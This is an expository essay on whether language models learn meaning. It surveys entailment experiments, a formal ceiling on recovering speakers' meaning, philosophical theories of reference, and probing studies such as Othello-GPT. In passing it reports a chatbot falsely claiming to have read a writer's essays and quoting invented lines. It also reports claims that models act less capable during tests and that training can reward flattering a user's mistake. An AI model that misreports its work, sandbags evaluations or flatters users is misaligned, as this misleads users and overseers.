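To find out why the test was reversed, Merrill and colleagues measured how often people state what they have already implied. They took runs of six sentences from books, Wikipedia, news, restaurant reviews and other sources, and checked whether the first five entailed the sixth. The proportion that did ranged from 0.24% on Wikipedia to 1.88% in one collection of news articles. By their rough calculation, speakers who always avoided redundancy would produce fewer than one entailed sentence in 20,000.

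About 44% of the redundant sentences were repetitions, such as a reviewer insisting that the fruit in a beer was a lemon and not an orange. Another 36% were summaries or conclusions. For example, one reviewer complained for several sentences about watery oysters and then added that they were disappointing.

Speakers might repeat themselves in case the listener missed something. Merrill and colleagues devised a version of the test that should cancel this effect, but the result was still reversed, so such repetition is probably not the cause. They think speakers' use of explanations is a more promising candidate. After several sentences about watery oysters, "I was disappointed" takes little effort to understand, so speakers may be more willing to say it. This would replace c(y) in the formula with a term c(y | x) that depends on what came before. If the context lowers this term enough, entailed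 sentences become more likely, as in the experiments. But Merrill and colleagues could not fully explain why some constructions followed the original theory, or rule out that the models were misestimating the probabilities.

The reversal counts against the theory of speakers, but less against the idea that text carries information about entailment. The models' probabilities differ between entailing and non-entailing pairs, even though nobody gave the models labelled pairs to learn from. But choosing the direction of a test after seeing the results makes it weaker evidence than a successful prediction would have been.

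### A ceiling on guessing what someone meant

Entailment belongs mostly to the conventional meaning of sentences. Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, ask instead how often a reader can work out what a speaker meant on a particular occasion. They call the intended meaning M, the utterance U and the context C, which includes everything apart from the current utterance, such as who is speaking, where they are and what they said earlier.

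They measure uncertainty as entropy, written H, in bits. Two equally likely possibilities amount to 1 bit of uncertainty, and four to 2 bits. The uncertainty left after reading the utterance has two parts:

H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

H(M | U, C) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows the context. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is usually small, because people usually understand each other. I(M; C | U) is the uncertainty that the context removes.

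For example, a restaurant serves four dishes, and each is the usual order of a quarter of its regular customers. One of them says, "The usual, please." A waiter who recognises her knows what she wants. Someone who reads only her words has 2 bits of uncertainty, all of which the context would remove, so the equation is 2 = 0 + 2.

A standard theorem called Fano's inequality turns this uncertainty into a limit on accuracy. If there are k possible meanings and the reader guesses correctly with probability p, then

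H(M | U) ≤ H₂(p) + (1 − p) × log₂(k − 1)

H₂(p) is the uncertainty about whether the guess is right, equal to −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). The other term covers the cases where the guess is wrong and the true meaning is one of the remaining k − 1.

In the restaurant example, k is 4 and H(M | U) is 2 bits. At p = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.811 + 0.75 × 1.585, which is also 2. At any higher p, it falls below 2 and violates the inequality, so the reader can't be right more than 25% of the time, as we would expect from guessing among four equally likely dishes.

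Now suppose the words leave only 1 bit of uncertainty over the four dishes. At p = 0.81 the right-hand side is about 0.70 + 0.30 = 1, so the ceiling is about 81%. A reader can reach it if 81% of regulars order the soup and the rest divide evenly among the other three dishes. But if half order soup and half order lobster, the uncertainty is also 1 bit and the best possible accuracy is only 50%. The best achievable accuracy may therefore be well below the theorem's ceiling.

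More training does not raise this limit. A model's activations are computed from the words, so they cannot hold more information about what the speaker meant than the words do. The theorem covers any method of representing an utterance, even one learned perfectly from infinite data. Cheng and Cotterell also prove a version for continuous meanings such as colours, in which a guess counts as correct if it is close enough.

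### Invented languages, missing pronouns and colours

Cheng and Cotterell first tested the ceiling on six invented languages, each with 10 meanings, 10 contexts and 15 possible utterances. Ten of the utterances always had the same meaning. The other five meant something different in each context, so they were useless to anyone who did not know the context. The languages differed in how often speakers used each kind of utterance. A small neural network that learned to guess the meaning from the utterance stayed below the ceiling in all six.

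If speakers use the fixed utterances 60% of the time, the best reader is right on all of those and on a tenth of the rest, for a total of 64%. The ceiling from Fano's inequality for this language is about 81%, which is about 17 percentage points higher than the best reader can achieve.

The natural-language data came from Chinese television subtitles. Mandarin speakers can leave out a pronoun when the listener can tell who they mean. For example, someone can ask a friend the equivalent of "Have chewing gum?", and the friend understands "you". The dataset had 904,996 short utterances, each containing or implying one of 12 pronouns, and speakers had dropped the pronoun in 20.3% of them. A baseline that copied the pronoun if it was there and otherwise guessed "I" was right 85% of the time.

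The researchers trained small classifiers to predict the pronoun from the activations of six models, three of which were also trained on images. No classifier did considerably better than the baseline, and all stayed below a calculated ceiling of about 94%. The six models were fairly small by current standards, with 2 to 14 billion parameters, so a larger model might do better.

The true ceiling for someone reading the whole subtitle should be higher than this 94%, because the calculation distinguished only 13 forms, the 12 pronouns and a gap, and ignored the other words in the sentence. Those words can help, since a question about chewing gum is more likely to be about "you" than "I".

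The colour experiment used 38,975 successful rounds of a game. Two players see the same three colour chips, and one describes a target chip so that the other can pick it out. "Darkish red" may be enough if the other chips are green and blue, but someone who has not seen the chips could take it to mean many different reds. Cheng and Cotterell gave the models only the description and counted a guess as correct if it was within 0.2 of the target on a scaled map of colours. The calculated ceiling was 70%, and every model stayed below it. The true ceiling could be higher here too, because they had to estimate the remaining uncertainty with another trained classifier, which may have missed some of the information in the words.

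These experiments are useful mainly for measuring how much people leave out of particular kinds of utterance. People who say "darkish red" while looking at three chips, for example, leave out a lot. The experiments could not have refuted the theorem, because it follows from the definitions.

### Four results about different things

| Result | What counts as meaning | What the reader has to go on | Standard of success |
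|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions (2021) | The value of an expression in a context | Answers to finitely many questions | Never wrong |
| Entailment in theory (2022) | Whether one sentence follows from another | The exact probability of every text | Correct if speakers avoid redundancy, apart from near contradictions |
| Entailment in practice (2024) | Whether one sentence follows from another | Probabilities from real models | Better than chance |
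| Intended meaning (2026) | What a speaker meant on one occasion | One utterance, with any amount of training | As accurate as possible |

The positive theorem about entailment is consistent with the secret number, because an ideal model has the probability of every text, while the learner with the oracle must stop after finitely many questions. The theorem is also consistent with the ceiling, because an ideal model might identify that "The soup was cold and salty" entails "The soup was cold" and still be unable to identify which dish a stranger means by "the usual".

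Cheng and Cotterell draw a stronger conclusion from the ceiling: "what one cannot represent, one cannot learn". This is true of what a speaker means on a single occasion, but the ceiling does not prevent a model from learning meaning as Bender and Koller defined it, a relation that pairs each expression with all the intents it can convey. For example, a model might know that "the usual" means whatever the customer normally orders, and that in this restaurant it could be any of four dishes. It would then know everything there is to know about the phrase but, like a person who overheard the order from the next table, would guess the dish correctly only 25% of the time.

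None of the four results shows that a model's words refer to anything. In the 2021 theorem, the learner can tell which expressions match but not what they refer to. In the 2026 experiments, the researchers supply the correct pronouns and colours when they train the classifiers, and Cheng and Cotterell acknowledge that the models may not use the information the classifiers find. Whether the words of a system trained only on text could refer to things depends on what makes a word refer to something.

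### Long conversations and whole books

A reader rarely has to interpret one sentence on its own. Cheng and Cotterell count the earlier conversation as part of the context, but a language model can read it, and their experiments left it out. We can divide the context C into earlier text T and everything else S. For a reader who has both the utterance and the earlier text, the equation becomes

H(M | U, T) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; S | U, T)

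The reader now lacks only the information in the last term, which measures what the situation would reveal beyond what is already in the text. The same theorem applies, with the utterance and the earlier text together replacing the utterance alone. Adding the earlier text cannot raise the average uncertainty, so it cannot lower the ceiling.

Nadia's remark about the "unforgettable" evening shows how large the difference can be. Suppose someone who reads only the remark thinks praise and complaint equally likely. The reader's uncertainty is then 1 bit, and the best guess is right half the time. The earlier sentences mention a forty-minute wait, cold soup and no tip. If they make a complaint 95% likely, the uncertainty drops to about 0.29 bits and the best guess is right 95% of the time, even though the reader has not seen the restaurant or heard her voice.

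The same might be true of the Chinese subtitles. Cheng and Cotterell suggest that viewers recover the missing pronouns from the pictures and the social situation, but many of those pronouns might also be recoverable from the preceding lines of dialogue. We can therefore conclude little from their results about a model that reads the whole script.

Novelists write for people who were not there, so they usually include what readers need to follow a scene. If a character says "the usual" in chapter ten, an earlier chapter may have described her ordering lentil soup every Friday. The ceiling on how much of this kind of meaning can be recovered from a whole novel is probably high, though Cheng and Cotterell did not measure it. It will be lower where the meaning depends on something the author never wrote down, such as a private joke or a quarrel with a neighbour.

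Conversations vary more in how much of the speaker's situation reaches the text. Someone who types "Does this look infected?" without attaching a photograph has left out most of what a reader needs to answer. A chat model can ask for a description, which puts some of the missing information into text. Cheng and Cotterell analyse only single turns, so their theorem does not measure how much a few good questions would help. The limit it sets applies to every reader of the same text, however skilled, so it would not explain why a model forgets the lentil soup by chapter ten when a human reader remembers it.

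## Which theories of meaning allow a language model's words to be about things?

A language model might write, "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." The sentence looks false. Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that no consistent set of axioms of the usual kind can settle every question of arithmetic, while Giuseppe Peano, an earlier mathematician, is famous for a list of such axioms. But the sentence can be false about Peano only if the word "Peano" refers to him. If a model's words refer to nothing, the model has only produced a pattern that resembles a mistake, and has not made a mistake about anybody.

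In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, the philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and the linguist Tal Linzen (2023) imagine ants at a picnic whose tracks in the sand happen to form the Peano sentence. Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. Luke has said something false, but the ants haven't said anything. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the tracks or the message.

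This section covers whether a model's words refer to things, and leaves aside whether the model itself does. Words can refer to something even when whoever produces them does not. When the man in Searle's room copies out the Chinese word for "hamburger", the word may well refer to hamburgers even though he has no idea that it does. A theory of meaning can therefore allow a model's words to be about things without implying that the model understands those words.

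### Names and their histories

Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that credited Peano with the incompleteness proof. So his only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano but true of Gödel. If a name referred to whoever fits the speaker's beliefs, Luke's "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true, which is clearly wrong.

The philosopher Saul Kripke used cases like this to argue that names refer through their history. People give someone a name, others pick it up from them, and a chain of uses connects later speakers to that person. Hilary Putnam argued similarly about words such as "water". He imagined a Twin Earth where the liquid in the lakes looks and tastes like water but is made of a different chemical, XYZ. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on the two planets would have had the same beliefs about the liquid. But our "water"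 referred to H₂O and theirs to XYZ, because those were the liquids around when each word came into use. Putnam added that we defer to experts on what words refer to, so someone who can't tell elms from beeches still says something false by pointing at an elm and calling it a beech.

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to the objection that models receive only form, and form does not determine reference. People used the words in the training text to refer to things, and this history exists whether or not the model has any access to it. If one line of text was enough to let Luke refer to Peano, a lack of experience with Peano can't be what prevents a model from doing so. Whether it can refer to him depends on whether it belongs to a community of speakers whose use of "Peano" leads back to him. Mandelkern and Linzen think chat models look closer to Luke than to the ants in this respect, but they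 do not claim to have proved it.

They also imagine Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber with a text screen that responds to his brainwaves. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" and, eventually, the sentence about Peano. Most people would probably agree that he is talking about Peano. The example is persuasive partly because Izzy is human and wants to get out, so he is not a perfect stand-in for a model. But it does show that someone can be isolated from the world and still refer to things in it.

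On a causal theory, whether a word refers depends on where it came from, which explains why Putnam's brain in a vat seems to show the opposite of Izzy's case. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Putnam argued in 1981 that a brain wired to a computer-generated world could not use its words "brain" and "vat" to refer to brains or vats. Izzy and the model got their words from people who had dealt with the things in question, but the brain did not. Two models with identical parameters could therefore differ in whether their words refer. The words of a model trained on a library that ants had written by accident would refer to nothing, even if every letter in the library matched ours.

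Exposure to a word may not be enough to inherit its reference. Kripke required that someone who picks up a name intend to use it for the same person as the speaker they learned it from. In his example, someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark doesn't meet this requirement. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, think models don't meet it either. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that any such intention must demand very little, since small children refer to things without thinking about speech communities. They leave open whether models have even this minimal intention. A causal theory therefore removes the objection that models have never met Peano, but it doesn't by itself show that their words refer to him.

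Another difficulty is that many people share a name. Hattiangadi and Schoubye point out that there are millions of Muhammads. If the main source of a name in the training data determined its reference, then when a model told some other Muhammad his credit score, it might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026), the physicist Joo Yull Rhee accepts that chains of use connect a model's words to things, but says that they don't explain how a model can distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas. Rhee's explanation is that training turns the patterns of use around a name into numerical relations, and the context then activates only some of these. This makes the Muhammad example less worrying, because the surrounding words can select the right person.

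### What a model's internal states are for

Harnad asked how a machine's symbols could mean something to the machine. A neural network computes with vectors, so Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, ask how a vector could be about something in the world apart from any interpretation we give it. They found that researchers used the word "grounding" for five different things:

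- Referential grounding connects a representation to what it is about, such as "Peano" to Peano.
- Sensorimotor grounding connects words or concepts to perception and action, or the senses to the world.
- Relational grounding connects words to other words, such as "Peano" to "axiom".
- Communicative grounding is the work people do in conversation to make sure they understand each other.
- Epistemic grounding connects words to stored knowledge, such as the facts in a biography of Peano.

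In their view, the vector grounding problem is about referential grounding. Relations among words can't solve it, as Harnad's Chinese-only dictionary illustrates, but direct contact with the world isn't necessary. In Rhee's summary of their account, an internal state must meet two conditions to be about something. It must carry information about that thing through some causal relation, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

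The second condition comes from theories that explain meaning by biological function. A heart pumps blood and makes a noise, but its function is to pump, because that is why animals with hearts survived. The philosopher Fred Dretske thought a state's history mattered so much that an exact copy of a person, created by lightning striking a swamp, would have no real beliefs. He expected the states of most machines to be counterfeits too. But, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, his account seems to allow an artificial system to have genuine content if it gets the right history by learning.

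Language models do have a history of learning, so the question is what training selected their states for. Peano's work is causally connected to a model's parameters through its influence on what people wrote about him. But pretraining rewards predicting text, so if most web pages credited Peano with Gödel's proof, it would favour a model that did the same. On this description, the function of the model's states is to track what people write, whether or not it is true.

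Human feedback can change this. If raters mark down the sentence about Peano and prefer one about Gödel, training favours states that match who actually proved what. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some models, particularly those trained on human feedback, already have the relations to the world that meaning requires. They think a model doesn't need images or a body to have these relations, and that having either isn't enough. For example, a model that learns to match captions with pictures may have been selected only for that matching.

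This account's weak point is that raters reward answers they like. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites research showing that non-expert raters often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake. A rater who has never heard of Gödel may be happy with the Peano sentence. Training might then give a model's states the function of pleasing raters rather than carrying information about mathematicians.

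This objection is serious but not decisive. Natural selection did not reward truth for its own sake either, but our perceptions still carry information about the world because animals that misjudged cliffs tended to die. Similarly, a model often has to get the facts right to please a well-informed rater. The link to facts is clearer when a program checks the model's answers during training, since a wrong sum gets no reward even if a rater would have liked it. The account therefore seems to support reference more strongly for some subjects than for others, and more strongly for current chat models than for models that have only learned to predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that none of this shows that models understand anything.

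### Meaning from inference

According to conceptual role theories, what a state means depends on its connections to the system's other states. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a state might represent kiwis because of its connections to states for "bird" and "flightless". Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill used this kind of theory in 2022 to answer Bender and Koller, arguing that a model can recover much of what words mean from the relations among them, without access to the things the words are about.

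The theory works best for logical words. The meaning of "and" plausibly depends on two rules: from A and B we may infer "A and B", and from "A and B" we may infer either part. If a model reliably follows these rules, it seems to use "and" with the same meaning we do. Similarly, a model can infer from the sentence about Peano that somebody proved something about arithmetic, and that a complete set of axioms for arithmetic will be hard to find. Mandelkern and Linzen agree that a model should be able to learn such connections between words, since they are exactly what it trains on.

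Names are much harder for this theory. In Luke's reasoning, "Peano" plays the role of a name for the person who proved incompleteness. If this role determined whom the name refers to, Luke would be talking about Gödel and would be right by accident. Twin Earth creates the same problem for "water", because people on both planets draw the same inferences but refer to different liquids. The approach in Piantadosi and Hill's *Meaning without reference in large language models* can explain how a model's words have meaning in one sense, but not how "Peano" could be about Peano in particular.

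One possible reply is that the structure of a whole language is so rich that it fits the world in only one way. The computer scientist Anders Søgaard has argued along these lines, noting that language models' vectors are arranged in nearly the same way across different languages, and in a similar way to perceptual and physical spaces. Such a match would rule out many wrong interpretations. But Putnam designed Twin Earth so that the structures are identical, so more of the same structure would not settle which world the words are about.

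Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the theory fails even for "and". An AND-gate is an electronic circuit that outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, and the same pattern could describe lights, switches or voltages. They say the pattern amounts to the word "and" only if the things it joins can be true or false, and they deny that a model's sentences can be either. This denial depends on their argument about intentions, so the example is not a separate reason to reject Piantadosi and Hill's account of "and".

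### Does meaning require an intention?

Paul Grice proposed in 1957 that to mean something by an utterance is to intend it to affect an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. Nadia, for example, wants the waiter to take "unforgettable" as a complaint because he recognises that she means it as one. Grice hoped to explain what words mean in terms of what speakers mean by them. David Kaplan later went further and held that a speaker's intention settles which word they have used. If someone says there is a "racket" in the closet, their intention settles whether they used the word for a noise or the word for a piece of sports equipment.

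Hattiangadi and Schoubye build a short argument on this tradition:

1. An output has a literal meaning only if whatever produced it has certain intentions and other attitudes.
2. Language models do not have these attitudes.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." She takes it for the flying animal, but everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment. They expect most people to judge that she has said something false, and conclude that her intention determined which kind of bat she was talking about. They then extend the point to unambiguous words. Any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages, so something must connect a speaker to one set of conventions. For example, "boot" can mean part of a car in Britain but means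 footwear in Canada. They don't require speakers to think about any of this, as long as a concept explains why they use the word.

They give several reasons for the second premise. A model breaks text into frequent sequences of letters, perhaps splitting "Jackson" into "Ja", "ck" and "son", which discards information about which units have meaning. It gives "bat" the same vector in both senses. The same kind of network can process proteins or brain scans, and nothing in it indicates that its numbers stand for words. Training also rewards only predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers which train to take and says so, while a model calculates which tokens are likely to come next.

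The first three reasons mostly concern the start of the calculation. The word "bat" enters the network as the same vector every time, but in a transformer the later vectors depend on context, as Schüle explained with the two senses of "play". Human readers also start with letters that mean nothing on their own. An untrained network could learn about either proteins or prose, but training changes its parameters, so we can infer little from the design's flexibility about what the trained model represents.

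*They Infer What You Meant* (Kwon, 2026) provides some direct evidence that models also keep track of why people say things. It used a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activations, to tell whether people who shared something with a model wanted recognition or an evaluation. The probe worked in six models from four families, and also in base versions of the models. By default, three of the six failed to act on this information, and might criticise the code when someone only wanted to show off a finished project. These results count against the claim that models lose all information about communicative purpose. They don't show that a model has purposes of its own, since representing someone's intention is different from intending something.

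Stone and Stojnić accept that models probably lack the intentions Grice had in mind. Training adjusts a model to produce text that scores highly, and the scores may not consistently favour text that expresses any particular claim. But they reject the first premise. In their example, a doctor points at Room 9 and tells a nurse, "She should receive her medication in two hours." The doctor means Mary, at six o'clock, but Mary has swapped rooms with Jane and the doctor's watch has stopped. The nurse gives the medicine to Jane at the wrong time and can fairly claim to have followed the instructions, because the words had a meaning the doctor didn't intend.

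The example shows that words can mean something other than what the speaker has in mind, but not that they can have meaning without any intention behind them. The doctor was still trying to speak English and to tell the nurse something. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could say that these more general attitudes connected the doctor's words to the conventions of English.

Stone and Stojnić also argue that critics of chatbots need the words to have meaning. They discuss a 2025 conversation in which ChatGPT told the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays, "every word", and quoted lines she had not written. We can call these statements false only if we take them in their ordinary sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can reply that readers give the output an "ersatz meaning" by pretending that a competent speaker produced it. The sentence about Peano would then be false within the pretence.

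This reply is consistent, but the pretence then serves nearly every purpose that meaning would. It lets readers sort a model's true sentences from its false ones and gain knowledge from the true ones. If ersatz meaning is enough for that, the claim that outputs are meaningless has few consequences for readers. It still bears on whether the model has told us anything, which is perhaps what Hattiangadi and Schoubye care about most.

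They also consider a comparison with photocopiers, which have no intentions but produce meaningful copies. They agree that a photocopy of *Silent Spring* is meaningful, because it preserves what Rachel Carson wrote and meant. They argue that models are different by imagining a community whose language has the same word patterns as English but different meanings. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same parameters as one trained on ours. This is a good argument against the view that the parameters alone determine what the words mean. But Kripke and Putnam would have expected this result, since speakers on Earth and Twin Earth can also have the same thoughts in their heads and refer to different things.

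### Language games and answering for what one says

Ludwig Wittgenstein thought words get their meaning from their use in shared activities, which he called language games. The philosopher Robert Brandom describes one of these as the game of giving and asking for reasons. In this game, a student who says in class that Peano proved incompleteness takes on a commitment. If the teacher asks for a source, the student has to defend the claim or withdraw it.

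In *Asymmetric Communication*, Fenoglio (2026) argues that a language model never takes on such commitments. People decide whether its output is correct, only people are accountable for it, and it has whatever standing its readers give it. If someone copies the sentence about Peano into an essay, they are responsible for the mistake. On this view, tokens get their meaning when people interpret and assess them, and making the model more capable would not change that.

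When challenged, a current chat model will often defend its claim about Peano, or apologise and name Gödel. Fenoglio does not count this as taking part in the game, because a participant must be open to sanctions and bear the consequences of being wrong. Fenoglio acknowledges that no behaviour could satisfy this criterion, but leaves open whether future institutions could put an artificial system in a position to meet it.

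This is a reasonable account of responsibility but a less convincing account of what words mean. Stone and Stojnić warn that if we attribute the meaning of chatbot text to its readers, we might easily conclude that all meaning comes from the audience, including the meaning of what people say. Yet an unopened letter still seems to have meaning. Fenoglio can answer that its writer is accountable for it, but then meaning comes from accountability rather than from the reader's uptake.

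Other readers of Wittgenstein are less strict. Fenoglio mentions O'Connor, who concludes that we cannot tell from behaviour alone whether models are fellow participants in language games. Fenoglio also mentions Mallory, who thinks Wittgenstein helps explain how a model can use language coherently without understanding it as people do. If meaning is simply use, one could also say that "Peano" means the same in the model's sentence as in anyone else's, because the model uses the name much as English speakers do.

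### Dennett and the intentional stance

Most of these theories assume a difference between being about something and being usefully interpreted as being about it. Dennett denied that there is such a difference. He said that we take the intentional stance towards something when we predict its behaviour by attributing beliefs and desires to it. If the predictions work well, he held, the thing has beliefs in the only sense in which anyone does, whether it is a person or a machine.

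If we attribute to the model the belief that Peano proved incompleteness, we would expect it to mention the proof when someone asks why Peano is famous, and to leave it out of a summary of Gödel's career. The attribution is useful if the model does both, but not much use if it credits Peano in one reply and Gödel in the next. The answer therefore depends on the model's behaviour and comes in degrees.

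Critics object that aboutness doesn't seem to depend on what anyone finds useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a photograph of Alan Turing, which is still of Turing even if the viewer takes him for somebody else. Some philosophers also see a regress in Dennett's view. Interpreting a system means having thoughts about it, so if all aboutness comes from interpretation, the interpreter's thoughts seem to need an interpreter too.

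Dennett accepted that his own mind was no exception, and he put the burden of proof on his opponents. On his view, if a model and a person both say "Peano", and we can predict both equally well by attributing beliefs about Peano, Searle has to explain what original intentionality the person has that the model lacks. Searle eventually answered that the difference is a connection to consciousness.

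### Does understanding require consciousness?

In his later work Searle held that a state has original intentionality only if it is at least potentially conscious. The philosopher Terence Horgan has defended a related theory, phenomenal intentionality, which holds that the most basic kind of aboutness comes from experience, from what it is like to have a thought. If this theory is right and a language model has no experiences, its sentence about Peano is about him only in the derived sense, however much mathematics the model can do.

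Luke's case is also a problem for this theory. When he thinks of Peano, his experience might be the same if the name had originally belonged to Gödel, so experience alone doesn't seem to determine which of the two men he has in mind. A defender can answer that experience makes Luke's thought about somebody, and the history of the name determines who that is. But then even a conscious being needs something like Kripke's chain to refer to Peano.

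Many mental states are about things even when we are not conscious of them. A sleeping logician still believes that Gödel proved incompleteness. Searle allowed for this by requiring only that such states be "potentially" conscious, since the logician can wake up and think about the belief. But the belief seems to be about Gödel even during sleep, and no present experience explains why. Søgaard, following Dennett, argues that understanding language can be unconscious and so does not require consciousness. Havlík (2023), in *Meaning and understanding in large language models*, discusses this argument and also concludes that models can understand language rather than just simulate understanding.

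In *Why I believe current AI models can really think and understand*, the writer Andy Masley (2026) argues at greater length for the same conclusion, using a distinction drawn by the philosopher Ned Block. Phenomenal consciousness is the first-person experience of being someone, and access consciousness is the availability of information to many parts of a mind at once. Masley argues that thinking and understanding mostly don't depend on consciousness, and that where they do, they depend on access consciousness, which current models can replicate. He does not claim that models have experiences. He compares "understand" to "lift", which once applied only to people and animals, but which we now use for forklifts without supposing that they feel the weight.

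Masley denies that the disagreement is only about words. Many people who say that AI can't really think also infer that it can't discover anything new or reason about a case it hasn't seen before. That inference looks bad in late 2026. In *Unconscious by default?*, the neuroscientist Steve Fleming (2026) describes AI's "staggering advances in mathematics" in a matter of weeks. But Searle never made that inference, since the room in his argument gives perfect answers. Masley's argument therefore works well against people who expect unconscious machines to fail, but less well against people who think understanding is partly a matter of experience and accept that machines may do everything else.

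If experience is necessary, it matters whether models have any, and well-known scientists disagree about this. *AI是否有意识？* ("Is AI conscious?"; 虎嗅网, 2026), an article on the Chinese technology site Huxiu, reports that the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton believes models are already conscious, partly because they act less capable during tests and ask whether someone is testing them. The biologist Richard Dawkins concluded the same after long conversations with Claude. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that both were arguing from personal incredulity, since being unable to imagine how an unconscious machine could talk like this does not show that the machine is conscious. In *The Mythology of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth (2026) argues that consciousness is more likely a property of life than of computation. Fleming finds confident statements on either side dubious.

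Asking the models whether they understand doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an exchange in which ChatGPT said that it understood English words and, a few questions later, that it didn't truly understand meaning. Its training data contained plenty of material for both answers.

Applied to a model trained only to predict text, the theories come out as follows:

| Theory | What it requires for words to be about things | Does a text-trained model meet it? |
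|---|---|---|
| Causal-historical | A chain of uses leading back to the thing, and a place in the community that uses the word | It has the chain; its place in the community is disputed |
| Function and training history | Internal states that carry information about the thing and were selected to do so | Doubtful from prediction alone; more plausible after human feedback |
| Conceptual role | The right inferences between words | Largely, but this gives meaning without settling reference |
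| Intention-based | An intention to use the word with its meaning | Probably not in Grice's full sense; disputed for lighter intentions |
| Language games, in Fenoglio's version | A position in which one answers for one's claims | No, though people can give its output a use |
| Intentional stance | Behaviour that we can predict by attributing beliefs | Yes, to the extent that the predictions work |
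| Phenomenal intentionality | Conscious experience | Unknown, with no agreed test |

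## Do language models build internal models of what their texts describe?

Searle complained that his critics had little evidence, besides the correct answers, that anything in the room understood Chinese. Researchers can now look inside a language model for more evidence, such as a structure that tracks whether Nadia's soup is cold and determines what the model outputs about the soup.

### Probes, edits and ablation

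As a language model reads a token, each of its layers produces a list of numbers called activations. To look for the temperature of the soup, a researcher could run the model on a thousand short stories, half with hot soup and half with cold, and record the activations of one layer. The researcher then trains a probe (a small classifier) to tell the two halves apart from the activations alone. Beckmann and Queloz give the formula for a linear probe, the simplest kind, in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025):

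score = w · x + b

Here x is the list of activations, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. In this example, a positive score means "cold". Suppose the layer has two activations, and training gives w = (2, −1) and b = −0.5. A story that produces the activations (1, 0.5) scores 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so the probe classifies its soup as cold.

If the probe works on new stories, the layer contains enough information to determine the soup's temperature, but this alone is weak evidence that the model represents what the story describes. The probe may only detect the word "cold", so the test should include stories in which a waiter reheats cold soup. A complicated probe might also compute the temperature itself from traces of the input, so researchers train the same probe on a network with random parameters for comparison. The model also may never use the information the probe finds.

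To test whether a model uses the information in its activations, researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Subtracting 0.4 × w from (1, 0.5) gives (0.2, 0.9), which lowers the score to −1. If the model now answers that Nadia's soup was hot, the edited activations were helping to produce its answer. Ablation is a cruder test, in which researchers switch off part of the network, for example by setting its activations to zero, and see what gets worse. Since switching off almost anything can do some damage, they also switch off the same number of randomly chosen parts for comparison.

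### A board game without a board

*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) applied these methods to the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each move must trap some of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc.

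The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It was given only the list of squares played in each game, with names such as "C5", and never the rules or a picture of the board. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To check whether it had just memorised games, they trained another copy without any games that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. That copy's error rate was 0.02%.

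They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes got more than 20% of squares wrong, not much better than on an untrained network. Probes with an extra layer got 1.7% wrong, compared with about 26% on an untrained network. Finally, the researchers edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square. Across 1,000 positions, the model's predictions after the edit contained an average of 0.12 errors, judged by the legal moves on the edited board, compared with 2.68 without the edit. The edits worked equally well for positions that no legal game can reach, which could not have appeared in the model's training data.

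Li later compared the model to a crow that has listened to many Othello games through a window without seeing the board, and that starts calling out legal moves. Under its perch is a grid of seeds that matches the current position. When someone rearranges the seeds, the crow calls a move that is legal only in the new position, so few people would still say that it was just repeating sounds.

The failure of the linear probes left some doubt about whether the model itself represented the board, because a more complicated probe does more of the computation itself. Nanda and colleagues removed much of this doubt in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023). They trained linear probes to identify whether each disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, and these probes recovered the board almost perfectly. Earlier researchers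 had trained probes to classify discs as black or white, but the model encoded them as "mine" or "yours", which swap with every turn. A probe may therefore fail only because researchers chose the wrong categories.

Othello is an unusually favourable case, because the list of moves completely determines the board. Beckmann and Queloz point out that even here the model seems to rely less on its internal board near the end of a game, when simpler rules of thumb may be enough.

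### Colours, directions, places and dates

Van Duijn and colleagues summarise three other early studies of models trained on ordinary text. In 2021, Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour words inside text-only models resembled the arrangement of colours in human perception. Patel and Pavlick gave GPT-3 a few examples of direction words in a grid made of text. GPT-3 could then use direction words that were not in the examples, even when the researchers rotated the whole grid, but not when they scrambled which word went with which direction. It had apparently learned how the directions relate to one another, since rotation preserves those relations and scrambling destroys them.

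Gurnee and Tegmark found that linear probes could predict the coordinates of cities and landmarks, and the dates of historical figures and events, from Llama-2's activations. A model could learn where cities are without seeing the latitude of each one, because many sentences about journeys, borders and climates constrain where a city can be.

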